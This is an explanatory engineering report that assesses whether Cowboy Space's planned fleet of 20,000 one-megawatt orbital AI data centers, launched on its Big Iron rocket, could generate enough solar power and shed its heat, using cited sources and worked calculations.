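# Feasibility of Cowboy Space's plan for 20,000 orbital data centers from 2028

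## What does Cowboy Space plan to build?

Cowboy Space Corporation is a startup in San Carlos, California, that wants to run AI computers in orbit and sell the computing to customers on the ground. It plans a fleet of up to 20,000 orbital data centers, called Stampede. An orbital data center is a satellite built mainly to run computer chips on power from its own solar panels. The company is developing a rocket, Big Iron, to launch them. The upper stage, which most rockets discard, would stay in space and become the satellite. Cowboy Space wants to fly Big Iron for the first time in late 2028. US regulators have not yet licensed the fleet.

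Each satellite would run on one megawatt (MW), or a million watts. That is a lot for a satellite: Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026) puts SpaceX's planned Starmind computing satellites at roughly a quarter of a megawatt each. For a data center it is very little. In June 2026 Yaffe (2026), the company's chief operating officer, took a set of slides to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, and used a 50 MW facility as the example of a new data center on the ground. It would take fifty Big Iron satellites to match one such building. All 20,000 would come to 20 gigawatts, or 400 buildings. (These are plain multiplications, not company figures.)

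### From power beaming to computing

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the stock-trading company Robinhood, started Cowboy Space in 2024 as Aetherflux. The company originally planned to supply electricity, using satellites to collect sunlight and send the energy to Earth by infrared laser. Reim (2025), in *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo*, reported that it had raised $50 million and hoped to supply the US Defense Department and disaster relief, starting with a demonstration of about one kilowatt.

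In May 2026 the company changed both its name and its main business. Cowboy Space announced $275 million of new investment, led by the venture firm Index Ventures, at a valuation of $2 billion. SatNews, a satellite trade publication, put the total raised at about $325 million, the sum of the $50 million and $275 million rounds. The company's own figure, from Yaffe's slides, is $365 million, which presumably includes smaller investments that it did not announce as rounds.

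The June slides still list power beaming as a line of business, along with carrying data by laser. But computing is an easier way to use sunlight in orbit, because a satellite can use the energy where it collects it and send down only the results, while power beaming requires getting the energy itself through the atmosphere and onto a receiver.

### Why put computers in orbit at all

The company's argument is mostly about electricity. Large data centers on the ground face long utility queues for a connection to the power grid. Howell (2026), in *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*, quoted the company's claim that average waits in major US markets can reach five to seven years or more. A satellite in the right orbit needs no grid connection and has sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds and no fuel bill.

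According to Yaffe's slides, an operator in orbit also needs no land, buildings or zoning permits, and an orbital data center can start operating in "weeks", compared with "years" for one on the ground. These estimates aren't comparable, because the one for the ground starts with the search for a site, while the one for orbit assumes a working satellite assembly line and an available rocket. Cowboy Space has neither yet, so a fair estimate for its first satellites would include the years of rocket development. The claim would be stronger if the factory and rocket ever ran routinely, because each additional megawatt would then avoid the wait for a grid connection.

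Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* lists heat, radiation and orbital debris as the main engineering challenges, but it also lists "space cooling" as an advantage. Both claims about heat have some basis. Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite has to shed its heat as infrared light from a large surface called a radiator.

### One mission, from liftoff to computing

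Big Iron would stand 86 meters tall. *AQŞ kosmosda ulkan hisoblaş tarmoğini yaratmoqchi* (Matnazarov, 2026), an Uzbek news report on the design, gives a diameter of 4.7 meters. The body is stainless steel, built in sections that can travel by road. Like most rockets that reach orbit, it has stages, which are rockets stacked on top of each other, each with its own tanks and engines. Propellant makes up most of a rocket's weight at liftoff. Once the lower stage has used up its propellant, its empty tanks and big engines only add weight, and the rest of the vehicle can go much faster without them.

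Nine engines would lift the rocket off the ground. Cowboy Space calls the engine Clydesdale, and it burns methane with liquid oxygen. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) puts the thrust of each engine at 300,000 pounds, or 2.7 million pounds in total. After its burn, the first stage would separate and return to Earth for reuse. Matnazarov describes a company animation in which it lands on a platform at sea, much as the first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 does. Both rockets have nine engines on the first stage and one on the second.

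The upper stage continues on its single engine to a height of 700 to 1,000 kilometers. To stay in orbit, it must also move sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. At these heights, the standard formulas give a speed of about 7.4 kilometers per second and one orbit every 99 to 105 minutes.

In many low orbits, a satellite would spend about a third of each trip in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels generate no power. Cowboy Space has therefore chosen a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite in sunlight almost all the time. The orbit stays aligned with this line because the Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's extra pull slowly rotates the plane of the orbit. At the right tilt, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement around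 the Sun, so the orbit keeps the same orientation to the Sun all year.

Once there, the rocket stage becomes a satellite. Several of its parts take on a second job, as Woodburn reports:

- Nitrogen, which keeps the stage's tanks under pressure during the climb, pushes out the solar wings.
- The rocket's skin becomes the radiator.
- Ammonia, which the stage carries as propellant, becomes the coolant.

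With its wings extended, the satellite would measure 132 by 73 meters. A rectangle that size covers about 9,600 square meters, somewhat more than a soccer field, though the area of the solar panels can't be worked out from the outer dimensions alone.

This doubling up is meant to save weight. A company that puts chips on an ordinary satellite has to lift radiators as well as the rocket stage underneath, so it is "paying for that same metal twice", as Yaffe told Woodburn. An upper stage goes to orbit on every launch anyway, so using it there does save weight. But Cowboy Space would have to build a new upper stage, including the engine, for each satellite.

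The computing would then run on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI work, from Nvidia's "Vera Rubin" generation. They would sit in five racks, which are cabinets of chips that Nvidia sells as single units. Lasers would carry customers' data from satellite to satellite and down to the ground, with a radio link as backup for commands and status reports.

### How the design changed in 2026

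Cowboy Space published the plan in pieces. In May, Bhatt thought it was too early to give finer details, according to isstracker.pl's *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*. SatNews reported that the company had told the FCC its satellite design was unfinished and that it would have to modify the license before service began. The company did not show the rocket until October 26, at an event in Palo Alto.

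| | May and June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per satellite | 1 MW | about 1 MW |
| Mass of satellite | 20,000 to 25,000 kg (SatNews) | about 15,000 kg (Matnazarov) |
| Computing hardware | 792 GPUs (Yaffe) | five Vera Rubin racks (Woodburn) |
| Size in orbit | solar wings of 60 m (Yaffe) | 132 by 73 m overall (Woodburn) |
| First flight | before the end of 2028 (SatNews) | 2028 (Woodburn) |

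Two 60-meter wings, one on each side of a hull about 5 meters wide, would span about 125 meters, which is roughly consistent with the 132 meters in the October design.

If both figures describe the finished satellite, its mass fell by between 25 and 40 percent in five months while its power stayed the same. Each kilogram would then have to deliver about 67 watts, up from 40 to 50 in the May design (calculated from the published figures). It is somewhat unclear what the October figure covers. Woodburn gives "15,000+ kg" as what the rocket can carry to a sun-synchronous orbit. Because the rocket's upper stage is the cargo, that could mean the whole stage or only the equipment added to it. Matnazarov applies the figure of about 15 tonnes to the whole satellite, which is the more demanding reading.

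The GPU counts do not agree. Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, so five racks hold 360, less than half of the 792 in the June slides. Each GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, which Nvidia has at times counted separately, but five racks would then come to only 720. Five identical racks of any kind could not hold exactly 792 GPUs, because 792 is not divisible by five. Since 792 is eleven times 72, the June figure looks like eleven standard racks.

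The lower GPU count may reflect a change of hardware, since the plan in May was to use Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module, which SatNews describes as a product made for low orbit, rather than racks. Cowboy Space may also have found that it could not power 792 GPUs. One megawatt would give each of them about 1.3 kilowatts, including power for the processors, memory and networking around it. With 360 GPUs, each would get about 2.8 kilowatts. Until Cowboy Space publishes a new count, five racks and 360 GPUs is the better basis for judging the plan, because it is more recent and follows from a product that Nvidia sells. At that count, the full constellation would have 7.2 million GPUs instead of 15.8 million.

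Under the name Big Iron Express, the company now also offers to use its rocket to fly outside payloads that need up to a megawatt of power. This could bring in income before the constellation is large, although Yaffe conceded to Woodburn that government customers "want to see a completed rocket".

### What exists and what the company has announced

Cowboy Space has one satellite in orbit, Reason-1. It launched on October 1, 2026, on Transporter-18, a SpaceX flight that many small satellites share. NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026) gives the launch time as 11:32 a.m. Pacific, from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. The company built Reason-1 with the satellite manufacturer Apex, according to *Startup Cowboy is developing a rocket with upper stages*, a summary by Ukraine's space center. Its task, the old Aetherflux one, is to collect solar energy and send it to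 a receiver on the ground with a laser of about a kilowatt. In late October the first attempt was still some weeks away, and Yaffe told Woodburn that testing had found "zero red flags".

Reason-1 is evidence that the company can finish space hardware and get it launched on schedule, which many startups never manage, but it is very little evidence for Big Iron. Reason-1 flew on another company's rocket, carries no racks of AI chips, and has a laser that handles about a thousandth of the power that a Stampede satellite would have to generate and then get rid of as heat.

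The company has tested one part of an engine for its rocket. A team of about 30 people built the Clydesdale's combustion chamber, where the propellants burn, and had it ready to test in 90 days. They fired it in October at NASA's Stennis Space Center. A complete engine also needs pumps, valves and controls, and its test firing is scheduled for summer 2027, according to Yaffe's slides.

The same slides list, as of June, about 45 employees, a clean room and laboratory in San Carlos, in-house tests of how GPUs withstand space conditions, and machinery to make solar cells at a scale of 10 MW or more, enough for ten satellites. Their tasks for the following twelve months include "secure launch pad".

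The company has only announced the rest of its plan, which includes the assembled rocket, the reusable first stage, the unfolding satellite, the constellation, and a network of launch sites it calls Trailheads. It has also announced Reason-2, a computing test planned for 2027, whose description has changed more than once. In May, Howell reported a cluster of satellites for laser communication. The June slides describe a GPU system that would run intermittently and collect data on radiation damage. By October, Reason-2 was to run GPUs for paying and government customers, including work on weather data for NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Whichever version flies, it would be the company's first computing in orbit, perhaps a year before Big Iron is supposed to launch.

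The 2028 date is for a single launch. Wall (2026), in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*, reports a target of late 2028. Aviation Week's *Cowboy Space Details 'Big Iron' Launcher Plans* gives "before the end of 2028", and Nexithon Technologies gives December. Each rocket carries one satellite. If the schedule holds, the first flight succeeds and it carries a working data center, Cowboy Space will begin 2029 with one megawatt in orbit and 19,999 launches remaining. Foust (2026), in *Rolling their own*, suspects that satellite companies now developing their own rockets may be underestimating the task. Cowboy Space also warns investors in its slides that developing a launch vehicle is "an inherently high-risk endeavor".

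## Can each satellite generate a megawatt?

In principle, yes. A megawatt of solar power needs an area of cells that fits inside the outline Cowboy Space has published, with room to spare. The harder problems are making the array light enough for the rocket, opening it in orbit and buying enough cells for thousands of copies. (The areas, masses and times below are calculations from stated assumptions unless a source is named.)

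### How much area a megawatt takes

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces the Sun. A silicon cell with an efficiency of 20 percent turns 272 of those watts into electricity. Wiring, converters, heat, and years of radiation damage reduce that output. If these losses total 15 percent, each square meter supplies 231 watts, so a megawatt takes about 4,300 square meters of cells, or 45 percent of the satellite's 132 by 73 meter outline.

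Many satellites carry more efficient multi-junction cells, which stack several semiconductors so that each layer captures a different part of the spectrum. At 30 percent efficiency and with the same losses, a square meter yields 347 watts, so a megawatt takes about 2,900 square meters. As of June 2026, Cowboy Space was still "completing" its choice of cell, according to Yaffe's slides.

The panels can't fill the whole rectangle, because the hull, booms and gaps take up space too. SpaceX's AI1, a 150-kilowatt design that Tech Times described in *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), is a rough comparison. A reader commenting under Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite* attributes a figure of 250 watts per square meter to SpaceX. At that rate, AI1 would need 600 square meters of panels, or 43 percent of its 70-by-20-meter outline. This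 is weak evidence, but it suggests that 45 percent is a normal share for this kind of satellite.

### Power for the chips or for the whole satellite?

Each satellite has to power its pumps, lasers, flight computers and power converters as well as its chips. Turyshev (2026) assumes a total load of 1.25 times the power of the computing hardware in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

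It is not entirely clear which of the two Cowboy Space means by "1 MW". The June slides describe the payload as a megawatt of "compute with associated power generation and cooling", which sounds like power for the chips. New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026) instead repeats a press report that each satellite would generate one megawatt. The slides are the company's own document, so the first reading is probably right, but it is also the more demanding one:

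- If the chips get a full megawatt, the array has to supply 1.25 MW. That takes 5,400 square meters of 20 percent cells or 3,600 of the better ones.
- If the array supplies one megawatt in total, the chips get 800 kilowatts. Each of the five racks would have 160 kilowatts instead of 200, and the full constellation would have 16 gigawatts of computing instead of 20.

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researcher, estimates that delivering a megawatt to the chips requires 5,640 square meters of solar cells. This includes spare area at launch so that worn cells still give full power at the end of the satellite's life. This area would cover only 59 percent of the published outline.

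### Why a dawn-dusk orbit still has eclipses

The research group Forethought estimates in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, although sunlight in that orbit is not quite continuous.

Cooper and Nikas (2026) explain in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* why part of each lap passes through the Earth's shadow near one solstice. The orbit turns at a steady rate, so it follows the Sun's average position. The real Sun moves 23 degrees north and south of the equator over the year because the Earth's axis is tilted. The orbit is also tilted, by about 8 degrees past the poles. Near that solstice the two tilts add up, and the Sun stands about 32 degrees away from the direction the orbit faces.

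At 800 kilometers, the eclipse season lasts 74 days a year. The longest eclipse takes up 16.9 minutes of a 101-minute orbit, and eclipses total 234 hours a year. At 1,000 kilometers, the top of Cowboy Space's range, the season lasts 56 days, with eclipses of up to 13 minutes and a total of 130 hours. A fixed orbit can avoid the shadow all year only from about 1,400 kilometers up. PROBA-2, a European solar observatory at 725 kilometers, has eclipses of up to 18 minutes for about 80 days each winter, which agrees with the calculation.

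*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes an altitude of about 1,600 kilometers to stay out of Earth's shadow, and no higher because radiation and signal delay would increase.

Cowboy Space could run the chips on batteries during each eclipse. Running a 1.25 MW load for 16.9 minutes takes about 350 kilowatt-hours. If the batteries store 150 watt-hours per kilogram and the satellite uses 70 percent of that, they would weigh about 3.4 tonnes, more than a fifth of a 15-tonne satellite. The array would also need to be at least 20 percent larger to recharge them during the remaining 84 minutes of the orbit while running the chips. Without the extra panels, the batteries would add no computing over the season, because they would only spread the same energy more evenly.

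Pausing the chips looks like the better option. At 800 kilometers it would lose 2.7 percent of the year's computing, and a small battery could keep the controls and heaters running. But the chips would be interrupted about a thousand times a year, and the temperature swing each time would wear on the hardware. The satellites would be spread around the orbit, so even on the worst day only about one in six would be dark at a given moment, and work could move to the others by laser. That share would be smaller still if the fleet used both kinds of dawn-dusk orbit, because satellites that travel north on the dawn side have their eclipses around December and those that travel north on the dusk side have them around June.

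The company's application mentions batteries, according to New Space Economy, but Cowboy Space has published neither a battery size nor a plan for pausing.

### The array has to be very light

The International Space Station carries the largest solar arrays now in orbit. In Michigan Public (2026), Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says they cover about half a football field and generate about 100 kilowatts on average. He estimates that a 100-megawatt data center would need 500 to 1,000 times as much, depending on the orbit. By that estimate, a one-megawatt Big Iron satellite would need the power of five to ten space stations.

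The station has two kinds of wing. The original ones unfold like an accordion. The newer ones, which astronauts have added since 2021, unroll on springy booms and weigh much less per watt. The figures for both are approximate.

| | Original station wing | Roll-out station wing | Big Iron, 20 percent cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 310 m² | 110 m² | 4,300 m² |
| Power in sunlight | 31 kW | 20 kW | 1,000 kW |
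| Mass | 1,090 kg | 340 kg | not published |
| Watts per kilogram | 28 | 59 | not published |
| Mass of a 1 MW array | 35 tonnes | 17 tonnes | not published |

A megawatt of the roll-out wings would weigh more than the entire 15-tonne satellite. If the array may take up a third of that mass, it has to produce 200 watts per kilogram, over three times as much as the roll-out wings. It has to produce 250 watts per kilogram if the chips are to get the full megawatt. If the satellite weighed 25 tonnes, the heaviest figure from May, a one-megawatt array would need only 120 watts per kilogram, so the lighter satellite in the October design makes the array considerably harder to build.

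An array this light isn't physically impossible. Five tonnes spread over 4,300 square meters is 1.2 kilograms per square meter. A silicon wafer 0.15 millimeters thick weighs about 0.35 kilograms per square meter, and a protective glass cover 0.1 millimeters thick adds 0.25. That leaves about half of the mass for the backing, wiring, hinges and booms. Still, Forethought uses a very light array only as its optimistic case, and its conservative case uses one like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Turyshev is more pessimistic, with 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt for the array, energy storage and radiators together, or 29 tonnes at one megawatt. Cowboy Space hopes to save much of the radiator mass by using the rocket's skin, but that wouldn't make the array lighter.

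### Unfolding and steering it

The wings have to fit on a rocket 4.7 meters wide. Their 4,300 square meters of cells would cover the hull of the whole 86-meter vehicle more than three times, and only the upper stage goes to orbit. The wings must therefore launch folded or rolled into many layers and open correctly on the first try. In 2007 one of the space station's wings tore while astronauts were extending it, and Scott Parazynski had to repair it on a spacewalk, but a Big Iron satellite would have no crew to make repairs.

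The company has not published how the nitrogen would push the wings out. If the gas only drives the wings open, latches can hold them afterward. If it also has to keep them stiff, a leak or a puncture from small debris could make them go slack.

Testing on the ground would also be awkward, since wings this light could not support their own weight and would have to hang from a rig. Cowboy Space has leased a 291,035-square-foot plant in Kent, Washington, to build its satellites, according to Boyle (2026) in *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area*. The plant has nearly three times the area of the unfolded outline, but the tests would also need a clear space 132 meters long.

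Once open, the structure would bend easily. The lowest frequency at which a beam sways falls with the square of its length, so a 60-meter wing would sway about three times as slowly as a 35-meter wing of the same stiffness and mass per meter. The wings could start swaying when the satellite turned, fired a thruster, or suddenly changed temperature at the edge of the Earth's shadow. The satellite would have to keep its communication lasers pointed at distant receivers while the wings swayed.

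Gravity would also twist the satellite, because the Earth pulls slightly harder on the nearer end of a long object, which tends to turn its long axis toward the ground. For five tonnes of wings spanning 125 meters at an altitude of 800 kilometers, the twist would peak at about 10 newton-meters. The spinning wheels that turn ordinary satellites usually provide less than one newton-meter. The company could avoid much of the twist by keeping the wings flat in the plane of the orbit, with the long axis pointing at the Earth. But the panels would then lose 15 percent of their power in the middle of the eclipse season, when sunlight would hit them 32 degrees off perpendicular.

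Other designs avoid some of these problems by using smaller satellites. Data Center Frontier reports in *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies* that Orbital Compute, a rival, plans 100,000 satellites for 10 gigawatts, or about 100 kilowatts each. Turyshev also divides a megawatt among ten 100-kilowatt units, with an eleventh in reserve. If a wing jammed, one of those units would lose at most 100 kilowatts, while a Big Iron satellite with two wings would lose about half a megawatt.

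### Where would the cells come from?

The full constellation would need at least 20 gigawatts of solar power, or 25 if the chips get the full megawatt. Yaffe's slides list 10 megawatts of in-house cell-making capacity but do not give a time period. Manufacturers normally state capacity per year, so the figure is probably annual. At that rate, making 20 gigawatts of cells would take 2,000 years. The machinery makes sense for prototypes and the first few launches.

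New Space Economy reports that the application gives each satellite an estimated life of five years. Keeping 20,000 in orbit would then take 4,000 new satellites and at least 4 gigawatts of arrays every year, 400 times the capacity in the slides.

Whether the company could buy that much depends on the type of cell. A few specialist firms make multi-junction cells for space, and their combined output is probably several megawatts a year. A handful of Big Iron satellites could use all of it. Factories around the world make hundreds of gigawatts of ordinary silicon cells a year. A fleet of 20,000 satellites with one-megawatt arrays would need silicon cells with a ground rating of about 17 gigawatts, which would deliver 20 gigawatts in orbit because sunlight is stronger there. Spread over five years, that is around 1 percent of world output or less.

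So a fleet this size would almost certainly have to use silicon, which makes the larger area of 4,300 to 5,400 square meters per satellite the realistic one. Silicon also loses power faster under radiation than multi-junction cells do, so the wings would need more spare area at launch. The cells would be easy to buy, but someone would have to turn them into thin, folding wings that survive a launch. Building 4,000 satellites a year would require at least 47,000 square meters of finished array every day, nearly twenty times the area of the space station's eight original wings.

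## How would each satellite get rid of its heat?

Probably through large radiator panels, with some help from the rocket's skin. At a temperature that suits AI chips, a megawatt of heat needs about 1,650 square meters of surface, and the sides of the whole 86-meter rocket come to only about 1,270. Panels would make up the difference, and the satellite has room for them, but they might be too heavy. Cowboy Space has not published their area, temperature or mass. (Unless they come from a named source, the figures below are approximate or are calculations from stated assumptions.)

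### Why only radiation works

Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat because they do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. Longest Path Search's blog post *Cooling in space* (2026) describes a GPU as a machine that turns electricity into heat. Pumps and power converters add more heat. The lasers send some energy away as light, but Turyshev considers that amount negligible. A satellite that generates one megawatt must therefore shed about one megawatt of heat, or 1.25 MW if the chips alone use one megawatt. The solar cells also heat up, but the wings can shed that heat from their own surfaces.

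Forrester (2026) reported in *Cowboy Space wants 20,000 satellites for Stampede* that the satellites would use the cold of space to cool their hardware. The cold helps because empty space radiates almost no heat back. But a satellite in a vacuum can only radiate its heat away, because it has no surrounding air or water to absorb it as a data center on the ground does.

### How much surface a megawatt needs

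The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε σ A T⁴

- P is the radiated power in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter.
- σ (sigma) is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the area of the surface in square meters.
- T is its temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

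At 330 K, or 57 °C, a perfect emitter would give off 672 watts per square meter. A radiator with an emissivity of 0.9, which good white coatings reach, would give off 605. Radiating a megawatt would then take about 1,650 square meters of surface. A flat panel can radiate from both faces, so about 830 square meters of panel would be enough.

The heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a surface that is 10 percent hotter radiates 46 percent more heat. The last column of the table is based on each square meter also absorbing 150 watts from its surroundings, the figure Turyshev uses.

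| Surface temperature | Heat emitted per m² | Surface for 1 MW | Surface for 1 MW with 150 W/m² absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 413 W | 2,420 m² | 3,800 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 605 W | 1,650 m² | 2,200 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 766 W | 1,310 m² | 1,620 m² |

All of these areas grow by a quarter if the satellite has to shed 1.25 MW.

A hotter radiator can be smaller, but the chips have to be hotter still for heat to flow toward it. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks for cooling water that enters at up to 45 °C. The water might leave at about 65 °C, for an average of 55 °C, and the radiator would be a few degrees cooler. A radiator temperature of 330 K (57 °C) is therefore slightly optimistic for unmodified racks, and 350 K (77 °C) would require chips and cold plates that tolerate warmer coolant than their makers planned for.

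How much heat the radiators absorb depends mostly on which way they face. A white surface that absorbs 20 percent of sunlight takes in 272 watts per square meter when it faces the Sun, almost half of what it emits at 330 K. Coatings also darken with age and then absorb more. The radiators should therefore stand edge-on to the Sun, which is fairly easy in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite. The solar wings can face the Sun while the radiators stand behind them at a right angle.

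The Earth's heat is harder to avoid because the Earth fills a large part of the sky. It gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At 800 kilometers, a face that points straight down would absorb about 170 watts per square meter, and an upright panel would absorb about 50 on each face. A well-placed upright panel at 330 K would need about 9 percent more area than the simple formula gives.

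The radiators could absorb more sunlight if the company keeps the wings flat in the plane of the orbit to limit the twist from gravity. Near a solstice, the Sun will then be up to 32 degrees off perpendicular to the wings, and one face of each radiator could absorb as much as 145 watts per square meter unless the wings shade it.

### Can the rocket's skin be the radiator?

The upper stage's side wall can be part of the radiator, but it is too small to shed all the heat. Big Iron has a reported diameter of 4.7 meters. Cowboy Space has not published the upper stage's length, but 25 meters is a reasonable guess if it includes room for the racks and folded wings. The side of a cylinder that size has an area of 369 square meters and would shed about 220 kilowatts at 330 K, less than a quarter of the load.

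To shed the full megawatt, the same skin would have to run at about 207 °C (480 K). A stage 4 meters wide and 25 meters long, with 314 square meters of side, would have to run at 227 °C (500 K). Chips normally have to stay below about 100 °C, and ammonia can't be a liquid above 132 °C. A heat pump could raise the heat to a higher temperature, as a refrigerator does, but even a perfect one would need about 650 kilowatts of extra power, which would also end up as heat.

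A longer stage wouldn't solve the problem either. At 330 K, a hull of this width would have to be 112 meters long, much longer than the entire rocket. A wider hull would have more surface area, but Nexithon Technologies reports that the company sized the rocket to the width of a road.

The skin might unfold after launch. Even if the company could unfold all 369 square meters and radiate from both sides, the surface would have to run at about 404 K (131 °C). Much of a stage's skin also forms the walls of its propellant tanks, which would be very hard to cut open in orbit.

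The more likely design uses radiator panels as well as the hull. Yaffe's June slides list "Radiators" separately from the 60-meter solar wings. Woodburn's October account, in which the skin becomes the radiator, doesn't mention separate panels. Either the design changed or the October account left out some of the hardware, and the company has not explained which. If the hull sheds 220 kilowatts at 330 K, shedding the remaining heat would require about 640 square meters of two-sided panel, or about 910 with Turyshev's figure for absorbed heat.

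The satellite's published dimensions might include such panels. Two 60-meter wings would need to be 36 to 45 meters wide to hold the solar cells, but the satellite is 73 meters across. Radiators could account for some of the difference, but so could gaps between the cells or a different wing shape.

Stainless steel also makes a mediocre radiator. Bare, clean steel has an emissivity of perhaps 0.2, which would cut the hull's output from 220 kilowatts to about 50. The hull would need a coating that survives the cold of the liquid oxygen in the tanks and the heat of ascent. Steel conducts heat poorly, so coolant tubes would have to run close together. For a wall 3 millimeters thick, tubes every 10 centimeters would keep the areas between them nearly as warm as the tubes. That comes to about 3.7 kilometers of tubing on a 25-meter stage.

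Using the skin would save a net half a tonne or so by replacing about 185 square meters of two-sided panel. At 5 kilograms per square meter, that panel would weigh 0.9 tonnes, while thin steel tubing for the skin would weigh about 0.4 tonnes. The saving is useful on a 15-tonne satellite, but much smaller than Yaffe's remark about paying for the same metal twice might suggest. Separately, using the stage as the satellite's frame may save more.

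### From the chip to the surface

The heat has to travel from five racks to a radiator many meters away. It passes from each chip into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. Pumps push the warmed liquid through pipes to the radiator, where it releases its heat before flowing back to the cold plates. Woody Magazine's *Space Is Freezing. Cooling a Computer There Is the Hardest Part* (2026), an anonymous explainer, describes the same process on the International Space Station, which uses ammonia loops and radiators that turn to avoid facing the Sun.

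Ammonia suits this job because it carries a lot of heat and stays liquid down to about −78 °C. If the company paused its chips during a 17-minute eclipse, an aluminum radiator panel weighing 5 kilograms per square meter would cool from 57 °C to around −45 °C. Water would freeze at that temperature and could burst the tubes, but ammonia would keep flowing.

Moving a megawatt of heat takes about 10 kilograms of liquid ammonia per second if the ammonia warms by 20 degrees on each pass through the loop. If it boils at the cold plates and condenses in the radiator, about one kilogram per second is enough, because boiling absorbs so much heat. But boiling is harder to control in weightlessness, because bubbles don't rise and can block a channel.

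Ammonia needs a pressure of about 24 atmospheres to stay liquid at 57 °C, so every hose and joint must hold that pressure for years. It also attacks copper, the usual material for cold plates. Cowboy Space could either build ammonia-resistant cold plates for Nvidia's racks or keep a water-based coolant inside the racks and pass the heat to ammonia through a heat exchanger, as the space station does for its cabins. The exchanger would be easier, but it would lower the radiator temperature by several degrees, so the radiator would have to be larger.

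The ammonia would also serve as a propellant. Big Iron's first-stage engines burn methane, and the company has not said which engines would use the ammonia. It would probably go to small thrusters, which a satellite needs to hold its orbit, avoid collisions and come down at the end of its life. A thruster can heat ammonia gas electrically and expel it through a nozzle without burning it.

The satellite could use the same ammonia as coolant and later as propellant, because it needs much of its propellant only after the computers have shut down. Lowering a 15-tonne satellite from 800 kilometers until it reenters the atmosphere would take about a tonne of ammonia at an exhaust speed of 2.9 kilometers per second, and some of that could come from the cooling loops. Fuel for dodging debris while the computers are running would have to come from elsewhere, because the loops would still be cooling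 the chips.

### Leaks and punctures

A leak could stop the computing quickly. Turyshev considers a 25-kilogram cartridge of computing hardware that still draws 5 kilowatts after its cooling fails. The cartridge warms by about 0.4 degrees per second, so it would use up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. Turyshev concludes that the hardware must cut its power automatically, because commands from the ground would be too slow to serve as the main protection.

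Such failures have happened at the space station. In August 2010, an ammonia pump failed and shut down one of the station's two main cooling loops. The crew had to switch off equipment and needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. In December 2022, a docked Soyuz capsule lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide, which the Russian space agency blamed on a micrometeoroid. A Big Iron satellite would have no crew to repair it, and its radiator would be a far larger target than the capsule's.

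Engineers can limit the damage by splitting the radiator into separate loops with valves between them. With ten loops, one puncture would remove a tenth of the cooling, and the satellite could keep running its chips at lower power. Cowboy Space would also need valves between the loops and the propellant tank, or a single hole might drain both the coolant and the fuel. Thicker tube walls would stop more particles but add weight. The steel skin helps here because a few millimeters of steel would stop fragments that could pierce a thin aluminum panel.

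### Would the radiators be too heavy?

The space station carries the largest heat-rejection system yet flown. Its six main radiators have about 475 square meters of panel in total, weigh about 6.7 tonnes and shed up to 70 kilowatts. That is about 10 watts per kilogram, close to the 13 that Forethought gives for radiators of that era. With the same technology, shedding a megawatt would take 77 to 96 tonnes of radiators, several times the mass of the satellite.

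But the station is a poor guide to the lowest possible mass. Its radiators serve cabins as well as machines, so they run close to freezing, where a surface emits less than half as much heat as at 330 K. NASA also built them to last for decades. Recent studies assume warmer and lighter panels, and their results vary a lot.

| Design | Heat shed per kg | Mass to shed 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Space station era (Forethought) | 13 W | 77 tonnes |
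| Base case at 350 K (Turyshev) | 100 W | 10 tonnes |
| Light carbon panels (Forethought) | 170 to 360 W | 2.8 to 5.9 tonnes |
| Small tethered units | 400 W | 2.5 tonnes |

The masses in the table scale each source's figures to a megawatt. Turyshev's own case sheds 1.25 MW, which takes a radiator of 2,500 square meters weighing 12.5 tonnes. On a 15-tonne satellite, that would leave 2.5 tonnes for everything else, including the chips, solar wings and rocket engine. If the radiator's surface were at 330 K and Turyshev's other assumptions stayed the same, it would grow to 3,430 square meters and 17 tonnes.

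Part of the gap comes from how each study counts area. Turyshev multiplies the full radiating area by 5 kilograms per square meter, which gives 12.5 tonnes for 2,500 square meters. If a square meter of panel weighs 5 kilograms and radiates equally well from both faces, the total falls to just over 6 tonnes. Turyshev's wider range for radiator mass, 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter including structure and puncture tolerance, gives 5 to 25 tonnes for the same radiating area.

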